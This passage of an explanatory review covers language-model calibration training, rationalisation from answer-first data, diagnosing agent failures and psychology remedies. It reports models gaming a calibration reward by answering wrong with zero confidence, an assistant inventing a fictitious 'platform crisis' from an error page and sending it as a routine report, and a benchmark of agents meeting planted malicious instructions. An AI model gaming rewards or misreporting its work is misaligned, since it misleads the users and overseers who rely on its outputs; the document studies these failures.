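The calibration reward lowered the model's confidence and also made it a better guide to which answers were correct. AUROC rose from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.69, and nearly all of that gain carried over to the other questions. A user could use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check, though not very reliably.

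The calibration reward reduced calibration error much more than telling the model to think about its uncertainty. That instruction lowered the error of the model trained only for right answers from 0.37 to 0.34 on similar questions. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when told not to analyse its uncertainty.

However, an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, which is the inconsistency that Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method is meant to correct. These results come from one fairly small model. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

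### A reward that teaches a model to give up

If the developer rewards calibration alone, a model can earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in practice in a preprint on three small models, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

They also tested a subtler case, where the reward for a right answer stays at 1 but the confidence penalty doubles. If the model has probability p of being right, an honest answer earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. On a question the model would get right 30% of the time, an honest answer earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on questions similar to those in the previous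 experiment.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, with the confidence penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, with the penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Confidence penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on the hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. Near the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That may be better for a user than a confident mistake, but it also discards answers the model would have got right. The drop varied by subject and even within mathematics, where the doubled penalty barely affected accuracy on one set of problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another.

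Tan and colleagues also designed safe rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction. Such rewards could be useful where blaming the wrong cause is harmful.

If models were trained this way on explanations, they could also earn the reward by being vague, which neither study tested. Suppose a model has to explain a website outage and the grader accepts "a configuration problem" as correct. The model could give that answer every time, with well-calibrated confidence, and be of little help to the engineer. To prevent this, the grader would have to require a specific cause, such as an expired certificate on a named server.

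### Components that raise stated confidence

Researchers can look for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence and alter them instead of retraining the model. *Wired for Overconfidence*, an April 2026 preprint by Zhao, He and colleagues, applied this approach to Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a factual question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers replaced confident wrong answers in the conversation with the right ones, and kept the cases where the model's preference for high confidence numbers dropped sharply. They compared the model's activations before and after the swap and found that a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for the drop. Removing 3,000 of more than half a million connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Largely the same components turned up for different sets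 of questions.

These components seem to respond to whether an answer is the one the model gave, not to whether it is right. Replacing the model's answer with a plausible wrong one lowered the preference by 7.7 on the researchers' scale, compared with 8.5 for the right answer and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase. This fits the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that seeing its own earlier answer made Gemma too confident.

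To reduce the model's stated confidence, the researchers subtracted an "overconfidence direction" from the activations of ten components while the model generated its confidence number. The table shows calibration error before and after the subtraction, and with Platt scaling instead. Platt scaling is a standard method that adjusts the stated confidence using a formula fitted to questions with known answers, without changing the model.

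| Model and questions | Before | After altering components | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, facts of varying obscurity | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, search-engine questions | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, exam questions | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, search-engine questions | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

The figures for the altered models use whichever strength worked best on the same questions, which biases the comparison in their favour, but Platt scaling still did better every time. Zhao and colleagues treat the improvement mainly as further evidence that they found the right components, and don't claim that it beats Platt scaling. A larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, showed a similar improvement.

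The study reports no AUROC, so it's unclear how well the altered models could separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right a fifth of the time and gave every answer 20% confidence would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. On the obscure facts, the altered Llama model had a calibration error of 0.020 and a Brier score of 0.161. Its confidence may therefore have fallen without becoming much more informative.

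### How answer-first data teaches rationalisation

Training can also cause post-hoc rationalisation. Developers often have questions and good answers but no record of the reasoning that connects them. To supply it, they show a model both the question and the answer, ask it to write the reasoning, and train a second model on the result. The second model then has to reason without the answer, but it has learned from text that goes straight to a known conclusion, with little of the searching and backtracking it will need.

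*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (ICML 2026) proposes three measures of how much reverse chain-of-thought reasoning depends on the answer. The examples in the table are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical anchoring | The share of the answer's content words that also appear in the reasoning, excluding words from the question and giving rare words more weight | The answer has ten such words of equal weight and the reasoning uses four of them: 0.4 |
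| Trajectory anchoring | How much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token of the reasoning, on average | Uncertainty is 2.0 bits without the answer and 1.4 with it: 0.6 bits |
| Probabilistic anchoring | The proportion by which reading the reasoning makes the answer less surprising | Surprise is 3.0 bits per token without the reasoning and 1.2 with it: 0.6 |

Uncertainty here is entropy, which is 0 when the model is sure of the next token and higher when many tokens are possible. Trajectory anchoring can be high even if the reasoning never mentions the answer, because the answer may still determine which steps come next. Good reasoning ought to make its conclusion less surprising, so high probabilistic anchoring is suspicious only when it is well above that of reasoning written without the answer.

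The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The researchers tried that instruction, a more threatening version of it, and a method based on outlines. The scores below are the three measures, rescaled, and a lower score means less dependence on the answer.

| Instruction to the model writing the reasoning | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
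| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| The same, without revealing the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap but increased trajectory anchoring by about a tenth. A developer who checked only the words would have thought the instruction had worked. The researchers compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, which requires people to keep the bear in mind to check that they aren't thinking of it. Similarly, a model has to take the answer into account as it writes to avoid giving it away. The scores are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, and the instruction may simply have produced more predictable text. Whatever the cause, instructions to ignore an outcome, when given at the time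 of use, fail in a similar way.

In the outline method, the model first lists steps such as planning, retrieving facts, drawing an inference or backtracking, with a short note on each. The notes leave out results, so one might read "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline. It can still see the answer throughout, but the outline it follows does not contain it. Because models often left out steps or put results in the outline, the researchers also trained a model to write in this format.

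Students trained on that model's reasoning did best. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, Qwen3 32B scored 59.2%, compared with 49.2% for students trained on text from the threatening prompt. Hiding the answer also made students worse at following instructions over several turns of conversation. On a test of this skill, Qwen3 8B scored 38.2 with the ordinary prompt, 33.0 with the threat and 41.2 with the trained outline method.

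Answer-first training sharply lowered AIME scores whichever method the researchers used. Qwen3 8B scored 70.0% before this training, 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-first reasoning, and 44.2% with the best outlines. The researchers attribute much of the drop to rationalised reasoning, but the training questions came from general chats and contained little hard mathematics, which could have lowered the score even if all the reasoning had been sound. The 11-point difference between the two methods is better evidence for their explanation, since both used the same questions.

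Withholding the answer is a reasonable alternative. In a smaller test on open-ended requests, the researchers had a strong model reason three times without seeing the answer and keep its best attempt. Student models trained on these attempts scored 46.7, compared with 44.0 for ordinary answer-first reasoning, 48.2 for outlines and 55.1 for the trained outline method.

Accident reports and histories are also answer-first texts, because their writers already know how events turned out. A model trained on them may likewise learn to write towards a known ending. The ICML study did not examine whether this happens.

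### An experiment on rival explanations

None of these training methods requires a model to consider rival explanations before it reaches a conclusion. Ordinary training may even discourage doing so. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that a model trained to maximise its average reward can end up concentrating on a single answer.

An experiment could test whether practice with rivals helps. It would need several thousand software failures with planted faults. Starting from the same model, they would train three versions on the same cases:

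- **Direct:** state the main cause and a confidence.
- **Rivals first:** give two other plausible causes and an observation that would distinguish each from the rest, then state the main cause and a confidence.
- **Length control:** write about the evidence at similar length without naming rivals, then state the main cause and a confidence.

All three versions would receive the safe form of the reward that Damani and colleagues used. The version that names rival explanations could satisfy the format by listing absurd ones, and Hirt and Markman found that far-fetched alternatives did little to correct people's judgements. The researchers should therefore record how often the true cause appears among the rivals when the model's main answer is wrong, because a list that almost never includes it is not useful.

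The test cases should include types of fault and software absent from training. The main comparison is between the rivals and the length control, especially on AUROC for the new types of fault.

To test whether the training also reduces hindsight bias, the researchers would need a separate set of cases with uncertain outcomes, such as whether a risky update will cause an outage. They would measure each version's hindsight shift before and after training. To check whether the stated cause influences the conclusion, they could remove the log entries that support that cause and see whether the model changes its explanation.

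## Explaining an agent's failure after the event

When an agent (a model that acts through tools) fails at a long task, users often ask it, or another model, what went wrong. The log records what the agent wrote, which actions it took and what each action returned. Most research on these failures defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Reading the log can suggest which step that was but can't confirm it, because the log doesn't show what would have happened if the step had been corrected.

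Models are also poor at reading logs of real failures. On long, realistic runs, none of six leading models found the first mistake in more than a third of cases. Correcting the suspected step and rerunning the task gives better evidence, provided the tester repeats the corrected run and compares it with runs without the correction.

### False diagnoses that an agent stores and reuses

Reflexion, a method from 2023, lets an agent learn from failure without further training. After each failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do next. The system adds this account to the prompt for later attempts, so a false explanation can affect what the agent does.

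*Honest Lying*, a preprint by Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), examines old logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo using Reflexion on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulator. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. The simulator restated the task before every attempt, but afterwards the agent learned only whether it had succeeded.

Fifty tasks had at least one stored diagnosis. For 16 of these tasks, at least half of the diagnoses after the first were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 diagnoses for those 16 tasks named the right object. For the mug task, all 14 diagnoses were about a tomato and a microwave.

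Dixit and colleagues chose these tasks for their repetitive diagnoses, so the 121 failures don't measure Reflexion's general error rate. Checking for the object's name is a crude test, since a diagnosis can name the right object and still misidentify the step that went wrong. The researchers also took the right object for each task from a folder name in the logs. If some folders didn't match their diagnoses, that could produce a similar result, and the paper describes no check for this.

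To test whether the false accounts did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved, on the first attempt, two tasks that had taken it seven and eight attempts when it kept its diagnoses. It did not solve the other 14 within the ten-attempt limit.

This is weak evidence of harm because it rests on two tasks and the paper is inconsistent about the original runs. It reports that the agent needed 7.6 attempts on average to solve the 16 tasks, but a table lists none of them as solved. If the agent eventually solved the other 14 with its stored diagnoses, wiping the memory may have made things worse.

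The researchers then tried to improve the diagnoses.

| What changed | Diagnoses naming the right object | Tasks solved, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between attempts | – | 2 |
| The agent must quote the failed step before explaining it | Not reported | 2 |
| A program lists the failed actions for the agent to explain | 86% | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 2 |

The program searched the log for actions that had no effect and for actions the agent kept repeating. The share of near-copy diagnoses fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also restated the task, so the agent could name the right object by copying it from the prompt. The agent solved one more task, which is too small a gain to show that better diagnoses improved performance. GPT-4o mini named the right object every time but solved no more tasks than the agent with no memory.

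Dixit and colleagues think the underlying problem is feedback that reports only success or failure. Diagnoses became repetitive in 4 of 23 cases on programming problems, where a failed test shows what went wrong, and in 55 of 67 cases on a simulated shopping site with pass-or-fail feedback. But these tasks also differ in many other ways.

In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) had agents find the earliest step that the results contradicted and redo the work from there. On the same set of shopping tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got 50.8% right without this method and 55.8% when it used the method and judged for itself which requirements it had missed. It got 98.3% right when the benchmark's own checker listed the unmet requirements, without explaining how to meet them. Few users have such an exact checker, but the gap suggests that an agent needs reliable evidence of what failed before it can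 usefully diagnose the cause.

### How well models find the mistake in a log

Researchers call the task of identifying which agent and which step caused a failure "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

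People had to judge which step in those logs was decisive. To get more certain labels for *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed the beginning of successful runs exactly and then inserted one error. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known error location.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the 6,257 failures with text logs. Qwen2.5 14B, the best of three open models without special training, found the right step in 62.3% of cases but identified the agent, step and type of error together in only 15.9%. The RecordRoute program, which is much simpler and learns from the words in labelled failures, scored 88.5% and 63.7% respectively.

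RecordRoute beat the other methods but found the right step in only 27.1% of 218 natural failures, even after training on other failures from the same set. Natural failures may be harder to diagnose, but these runs were also longer, with about 27 steps on average against 6 records in the runs with inserted errors. Inserted errors may also contain telltale wording that a program can learn to recognise. Accuracy on inserted errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will explain a real failure.

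A method can score well at failure attribution without reading the agent's log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always blaming the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks. Any test of failure attribution should report how well such a rule does.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test. It covers 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, judging every step by what the agent knew at the time. Two annotators usually agreed on which step contained the first mistake (a kappa of 0.73).

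The best of six models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, found that step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A small model trained on labelled runs did better than all six, so the task is at least partly learnable.

The same study suggests that a model that blames the error message at the end of a log will often miss the original cause of the failure. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one.

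The agent never noticed its first mistake in 38.5% of runs. It may also be biased towards its own reasoning, which is a reason to have another model read the log. That model needs the whole log, but Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that existing benchmarks often record what agents wrote without the inputs they were responding to.

### Eight weeks of incidents in one system

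*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is a rare account of such failures in daily use. Wu runs a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, and documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. In each, something had gone wrong while every automated check passed.

In four incidents, a model turned an internal error into a believable story. In one, a logging fault saved a web error page where there should have been news. The model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine report.

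People reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, and unit tests caught almost none. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and found that the system's written safety rules had prevented none of them but could block a repeat 87% of the time. Rules that fit past failures well may therefore be of little use against new ones.

Wu's procedure requires a reviewer to identify three causes before fixing a fault: what triggered it, what spread it and what hid it. This discourages the reviewer from stopping at the first plausible explanation. However, the form has a space for each cause, so it is unsurprising that Wu reports finding all three in nearly every incident.

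The record covers a single system, and the people and tools that ran it also explained its failures. Wu owns the system, and Claude helped build it, write the incident reports and draft the paper. No independent reviewer checked the classifications. Wu included only silent failures with a finished report, so the record can't show what share of all failures were silent. The record is good evidence that models can turn errors into convincing stories in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about what caused each incident.

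### Changing one step and running the task again

A plausible cause in a log is only a hypothesis, and *DoVer* (2025) treats it as something to test. Suppose an agent opened an outdated file at step 6 and failed at step 40. It might have failed even with the current file. To find out, a reviewer restores the system to the moment before step 6, supplies the current file and lets the agent continue. As a control, the reviewer also reruns the agent from the same point with the old file.

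Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how a pattern in logs can mislead. They studied a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions, and 84.6% of its test tasks delivered those instructions in a response from an online service. Such responses also carried the instructions in 84.9% of the unsafe runs they could classify. This high share mostly reflected the benchmark's design, rather than a tendency of agents to trust such responses too readily. After adjustment for other differences between tasks, the odds ratio was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), which is no clear difference.

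The reviewer must restore both the agent's conversation history and its environment to their state before the action under review. If the agent deleted a database table, removing the deletion from the history doesn't bring back the table. The agent would then face a situation that could not have arisen, in which the table is missing but the history has no record of its deletion.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reruns to revise a diagnosis. A model names a suspect step, and the agent resumes from there with a message that corrects the supposed error. If the agent then succeeds, the model uses that result to refine its diagnosis. On four benchmarks, this method located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model to read the logs.

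If an agent succeeds after receiving a helpful message, that doesn't prove the corrected step was at fault, because good advice might also help the agent recover from an unrelated mistake. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested irrelevant messages and corrections at the wrong step. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, these controls ran with more randomness than the main reruns, which weakens the comparison.

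### When a restored run differs from the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether a restored system behaves like the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

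The saved files were identical, but they left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would have missed the problem. Saving the position too removed every difference. The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, but nobody knows how much they would affect a real agent.

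The paper proposes a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history:

- **Test the cause.** Continue the agent from a saved state with the suspected cause removed, replaced or attributed to another source. Alternatively, use a method that such experiments have already validated.
- **Include a control.** Continue from the same state without any change.
- **Check the restoration.** Measure how closely restored runs match a separately executed original, and set the acceptable difference in advance.
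- **Repeat the runs** unless the system can reproduce them exactly.

Current research rarely comes close to this standard. When two language models classified summaries of 41 papers on agent failure, one found only one paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent, and the other found three. None of the rerun methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, including DoVer, REFLECT and Who&When Pro, reports how closely its reruns match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that their own two experiments don't apply the standard either.

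Exact reproduction may be impossible with a hosted model, meaning one that runs on another company's servers. In one test, researchers sent a hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. A reviewer who uses a hosted model should therefore plan to repeat every test.

### A worked incident

Suppose an agent prepares a company's monthly invoices in 40 steps, and some customers receive two invoices. The agent blames an outdated instruction. An engineer asks a fresh copy of the model for other explanations, and it suggests two. The engineer then assigns a probability to each of the three.

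| Suspect | Initial probability | Correction | Result of one rerun | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6: the agent followed an outdated instruction | 50% | Supply the current instruction | Duplicate invoices | 7% |
| Step 14: a request timed out and the agent sent it again | 30% | Let the first request succeed | No duplicates | 90% |
| Step 22: the agent merged two customer lists without removing repeated names | 20% | Remove the repeated names | Duplicate invoices | 3% |

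The engineer first measures how often the agent avoids the failure without any correction, by running the task ten times from each of the three points with the original step unchanged. From each point, the agent notices and removes the duplicates in three of the ten runs. Correcting a step that didn't cause the failure therefore has about a 30% chance of appearing to work. She assumes that correcting the real cause works 90% of the time, and that exactly one of the three suspected steps is the cause.

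If step 14 is the cause, the probability of the three results in the table is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.441. If step 6 is the cause, it is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.021, and it is the same for step 22. Multiplying each of these by the step's initial probability gives 0.1323 for step 14, 0.0105 for step 6 and 0.0042 for step 22. Step 14's share of the total is 0.1323 ÷ 0.147, or 90%.

One rerun per suspected step can mislead. Even if step 14 is the cause, the run with step 6 corrected has a 30% chance of succeeding by luck. If it does succeed and the other two results are unchanged, the revised probabilities would be 62% for step 6, 37% for step 14 and 1% for step 22. The engineer would probably fix the instruction and see the duplicates return.

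She therefore runs each correction ten times in total. The agent avoids duplicates in four runs with step 6 corrected, nine with step 14 corrected and three with step 22 corrected. If correcting step 14 made no difference, nine or more successes would occur in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten runs. The same calculation now gives step 14 a probability above 99.9%, but this assumes the list of suspected steps is complete. For example, the request may have timed out because the agent made it too large at step 10. If so, correcting step 10 might also have prevented the failure, and step 10, as the earlier step, would be the root cause.

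If each step costs $0.05, the original run cost $2. A rerun repeats only the steps after the suspect, which is 34 steps for the first suspect, 26 for the second and 18 for the third. One rerun for each of the three suspects costs $3.90 in total, so ten for each cost $39, and the 30 control runs cost another $39. The total is $78, or 39 times the cost of the original run. Restarting from the beginning 60 times would have cost $120.

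*When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that even an accurate method may be unsuitable for live use if each correct diagnosis takes too many reruns. The engineer could save money by running each correction three times and then repeating only the most promising one, with its control. Every run must use a copy of the invoicing system that cannot send email, so that customers do not receive the test invoices.

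## Where findings about people do not carry over

Experiments on people are a good source of methods to try on language models, but a poor guide to which ones will work. Remedies from psychology depend on how people remember, search and feel. People can't look up what they used to believe, they struggle with long lists, and they dislike admitting mistakes. A language model may lack these traits, in which case a borrowed remedy can fail, do harm, or help for a different reason. In a January 2026 study, asking models to state their confidence usually made them easier to talk out of a right answer, although research on people predicted the opposite.

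### A test for borrowed methods

Anyone who wants to borrow a method can check it in three steps.

1. **Name the mechanism.** Say what the method changes in a person. Averaging two estimates, for example, helps because the second draws on different thoughts, so the errors partly cancel.
2. **Look for a counterpart.** Ask what in the model, or in the text it reads, could do the same job.
3. **Check on new items with a control.** Use problems the model can't have read before. The control should take as much writing and as many conversations as the method, but leave out the supposed mechanism.

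A method may still work in models even if the mechanism that explains its effect in people has no counterpart there. But then that explanation doesn't apply, so nobody can use it to predict where the method will stop working.

| What matters in people | Nearest counterpart in a model | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: people rebuild an earlier belief from what they know now | None in a new conversation | Ask the original question again, without the outcome |
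| Felt difficulty: a hard search suggests that few alternatives exist | Unknown, though weak items on a long list might have a similar effect | Give the finished list to a copy that didn't write it |
| Independence: a second estimate comes later, from different thoughts | Weak, even across separate conversations | Compare the average with a single estimate |
| Motive: people protect their self-image | Wording that implies which answer is wanted | Put the same pressure on right and wrong answers |
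| Unfamiliar materials: participants don't know the experiment | Often missing, because models have read about the classic experiments | Change the content, and separately name or hide the experiment |

### Memory

A person who has learned an outcome has to reconstruct what they believed before, but a tester can ask a model the original question again in a new conversation, as long as the model didn't learn the outcome in training.

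A person asked "What would you have predicted?" tries to recall a belief they once had, but a model in a new conversation never made the prediction and has to simulate one. The result depends heavily on the wording, and in Jhang's tests the hindsight shift was often slightly negative, so it is better to ask again without giving the outcome.

If the model made its forecast earlier in the same conversation, it can copy the number, so a hindsight shift of zero would not show whether the outcome had influenced its judgement. The tester should save each foresight estimate with the date and model version, because a company may change a hosted model without changing its name.

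### Felt difficulty

People who had to list ten ways a war could have gone differently became more certain of the actual result, apparently because they found it so hard to think of alternatives. None of the model experiments described here compared short lists of alternatives with long ones, so it is unclear whether long lists have the same effect on models.

Listing many alternatives to a known outcome might make a model rate that outcome as more likely, even if the model feels no difficulty in listing them. By the eighth item it may be writing far-fetched alternatives, and all of them are in its context when it estimates the probability. To test whether the list's contents cause the effect, a model could list either two or ten alternatives and then estimate how likely the known outcome had been. A fresh copy would read the finished list and estimate the same probability. If the longer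 list raised both estimates, its contents would be the likely cause. If it raised only the estimate of the model that wrote it, the cause would be something about having written the list.

A quota can also make estimates less accurate for a purely arithmetical reason. In a small pilot by Jhang, GPT-4o mini gave estimates on a whole-number scale from 0 to 7. Its average error was 6.1 percentage points when it gave one number and 14.1 when it had to give five different ones. Five different whole numbers span more than half of that scale, so they can't all be close to the right answer. The pilot used only six problems per condition, but the arithmetic applies to any short scale.

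### Independence

In another of Jhang's experiments, averaging barely reduced the error when a model wrote all its estimates in one reply. Four models gave several weighted estimates for each probability problem. The average error was 10.63 points for the top-weighted estimate alone, 10.56 for the plain average of all the estimates, and 10.51 for the weighted average. The models seem to have spread their other estimates around their first choice, so averaging doesn't help if the first choice is wrong.

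Asking for each estimate in a separate conversation prevents the model from seeing its earlier estimates, but they all still come from a model with the same training. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o each of 54 forecasting questions 30 times, with a setting that allows fairly random answers. In 78 of the 108 combinations of model and question, the answers hardly varied, so averaging them gives almost the same number as asking once.

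Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran into the same problem when testing the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. The model stated a preference and estimated how many others would agree. Bose compared the estimate with the share of repeated runs that agreed. The runs agreed with each other so often that the estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 points too low, the reverse of the human effect. Bose treats this as a fault of the method, since repeated runs of one model are not a population.

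Agreement among repeated replies can still help identify doubtful answers, as it did in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's experiments. But it measures how consistent the model is, and a mistake that comes from the model's training will usually appear in every reply.

### Motive and social pressure

Psychologists have found that people are harder to persuade when they are clear about what they think and feel sure they are right. If models worked the same way, asking them to state their confidence should make them hold on to their answers. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested this prediction on six models, the largest a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

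The models answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a social media post was hateful. They then received up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer, and a separate prompt checked their answer after each one. In one version of the experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5 each time they answered. The robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model started with the right answer and switched to the wrong one. The table lists some of the larger changes, all measured with the plain version of the persuasive messages.

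| Model and questions | Robustness without a confidence rating | Robustness with a confidence rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, hateful posts | 88.2 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hateful posts | 61.1 | 4.9 |
| Mistral 7B, medical research | 4.7 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hateful posts | 4.7 | 19.1 |

Averaged over all versions of the messages, robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. That count alone is weak evidence of a general effect, because at least 12 would fall about 12% of the time if each combination were equally likely to go up or down. The differences between models are more informative. Qwen 2.5 72B became less robust in all 21 comparisons, while Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B mostly became more robust. The human finding therefore doesn't predict what any particular model will do.

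Huang, Kwak and An suggest that rating confidence may bring out hidden doubt, that the ratings may have little connection with whatever determines the answer, or that the extra task may interfere. They did not test these explanations. The score is also flawed because it counts questions the model got wrong from the start as cases where the model resisted persuasion. A confidence prompt that reduced initial accuracy could therefore raise the score. None of the six models was a leading model even in January 2026.

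Other results from the study suggest that a model's apparent motives can depend on a line in the prompt. Telling GPT-4o mini that it had low self-esteem lowered its robustness by 19.2 points on average. On a separate set of questions, telling it to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised its robustness from 60.1 to 95.0, but the same instruction raised Qwen 2.5 7B's only from 39.2 to 41.8. All the messages argued for a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100. Before using such an instruction, a tester would need to check whether the model still accepts good corrections.

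People also tend to grow more committed to a view as they repeat it. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted that models would become more confident as they built on their own answers over five turns. It instead reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 3.2 points less confident, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The test was small, with 15 measurements per model.

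Psychologists also attribute the sunk cost effect partly to pride and regret. In the studies Bose uses for comparison, people were about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a failing project if they had already spent money on it. In gpt-oss-120b, the effect was never more than 2 points in either direction. However, the prompts stated outright that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would cost less, which made the right choice easy.

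### Familiar materials

When a model gives the answer people usually give in a famous experiment, it may be repeating a result from its training data. Bose tried to test for this by running each experiment in four ways. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook version or newly invented.

The tests included Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after several others have all given the same wrong answer. They also included the framing effect, where people prefer a sure result when the options are described as gains and a gamble when they are described as losses. The table compares gpt-oss-120b's results with people's.

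| Effect | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | New content, not named | New content, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% | about 37% |
| Framing | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points | about 50 points |
| Anchoring index | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity test, the model sometimes gave the right answer and then wrote that it would follow the group. It seems to have been imitating the behaviour expected of a participant, though the name may have worked as an instruction to conform. Naming the experiment had almost no effect on the two Llama models that Bose also tested.

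Llama 3.3 70B did conform when the prompt named the experiment and described the model as cooperative and keen on group harmony. It then gave the group's wrong answer in 46% of textbook cases but only 4% of cases with new content, which is consistent with having memorised the experiment. Memorisation doesn't explain the framing result, since that effect was larger with new content. The model may have learned the general pattern such experiments are supposed to show. Bose used only one scenario for each version of the framing test, and only the conformity test covered more than one model.

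This gives anyone testing a remedy for hindsight bias a reason to avoid Fischhoff's story about the Gurkas and to leave the name of the bias out of the prompt. A remedy such as "Avoid hindsight bias" deliberately names the bias, so the tester should compare it with a prompt that describes the same check without the name.

Rewriting a test item can also remove the cause of the error. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Jhang cites a 2024 study by Chadimová and colleagues in which models made this mistake less often after the trigger words were disguised. Disguising the words also removes Linda's resemblance to a feminist, which is what misleads people, so the models may have improved for that reason rather than because they no longer recognised the problem. New character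 sketches that keep the resemblance, like Jhang's sketch of Tomasz the birdwatcher, make a better test.

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that familiar problems can also hide a weakness. Leading models of the time did well on textbook-style probability problems that supplied every figure. Li and Rui then told six of them that Jason was one of 100 professors, of whom either 75 or 25 taught computer science, and described him as a typical computer scientist. GPT-4o estimated the chance that he taught computer science at 78% in the first case and 74% in the second. If the first estimate was right, the second should have been about 28%, because the odds of picking a computer scientist at random were nine times lower.

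In some cases, changing one word of the question, from "indicate" to "compute", made a model apply the rule. Li and Rui conjecture that training on worked mathematics problems taught the models a procedure that only certain wording triggers, but they did not test this. Jhang's newer models came close to the correct answers on problems that supplied all the figures, but older models could already solve problems of that kind.

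### Conflicting results on anchoring

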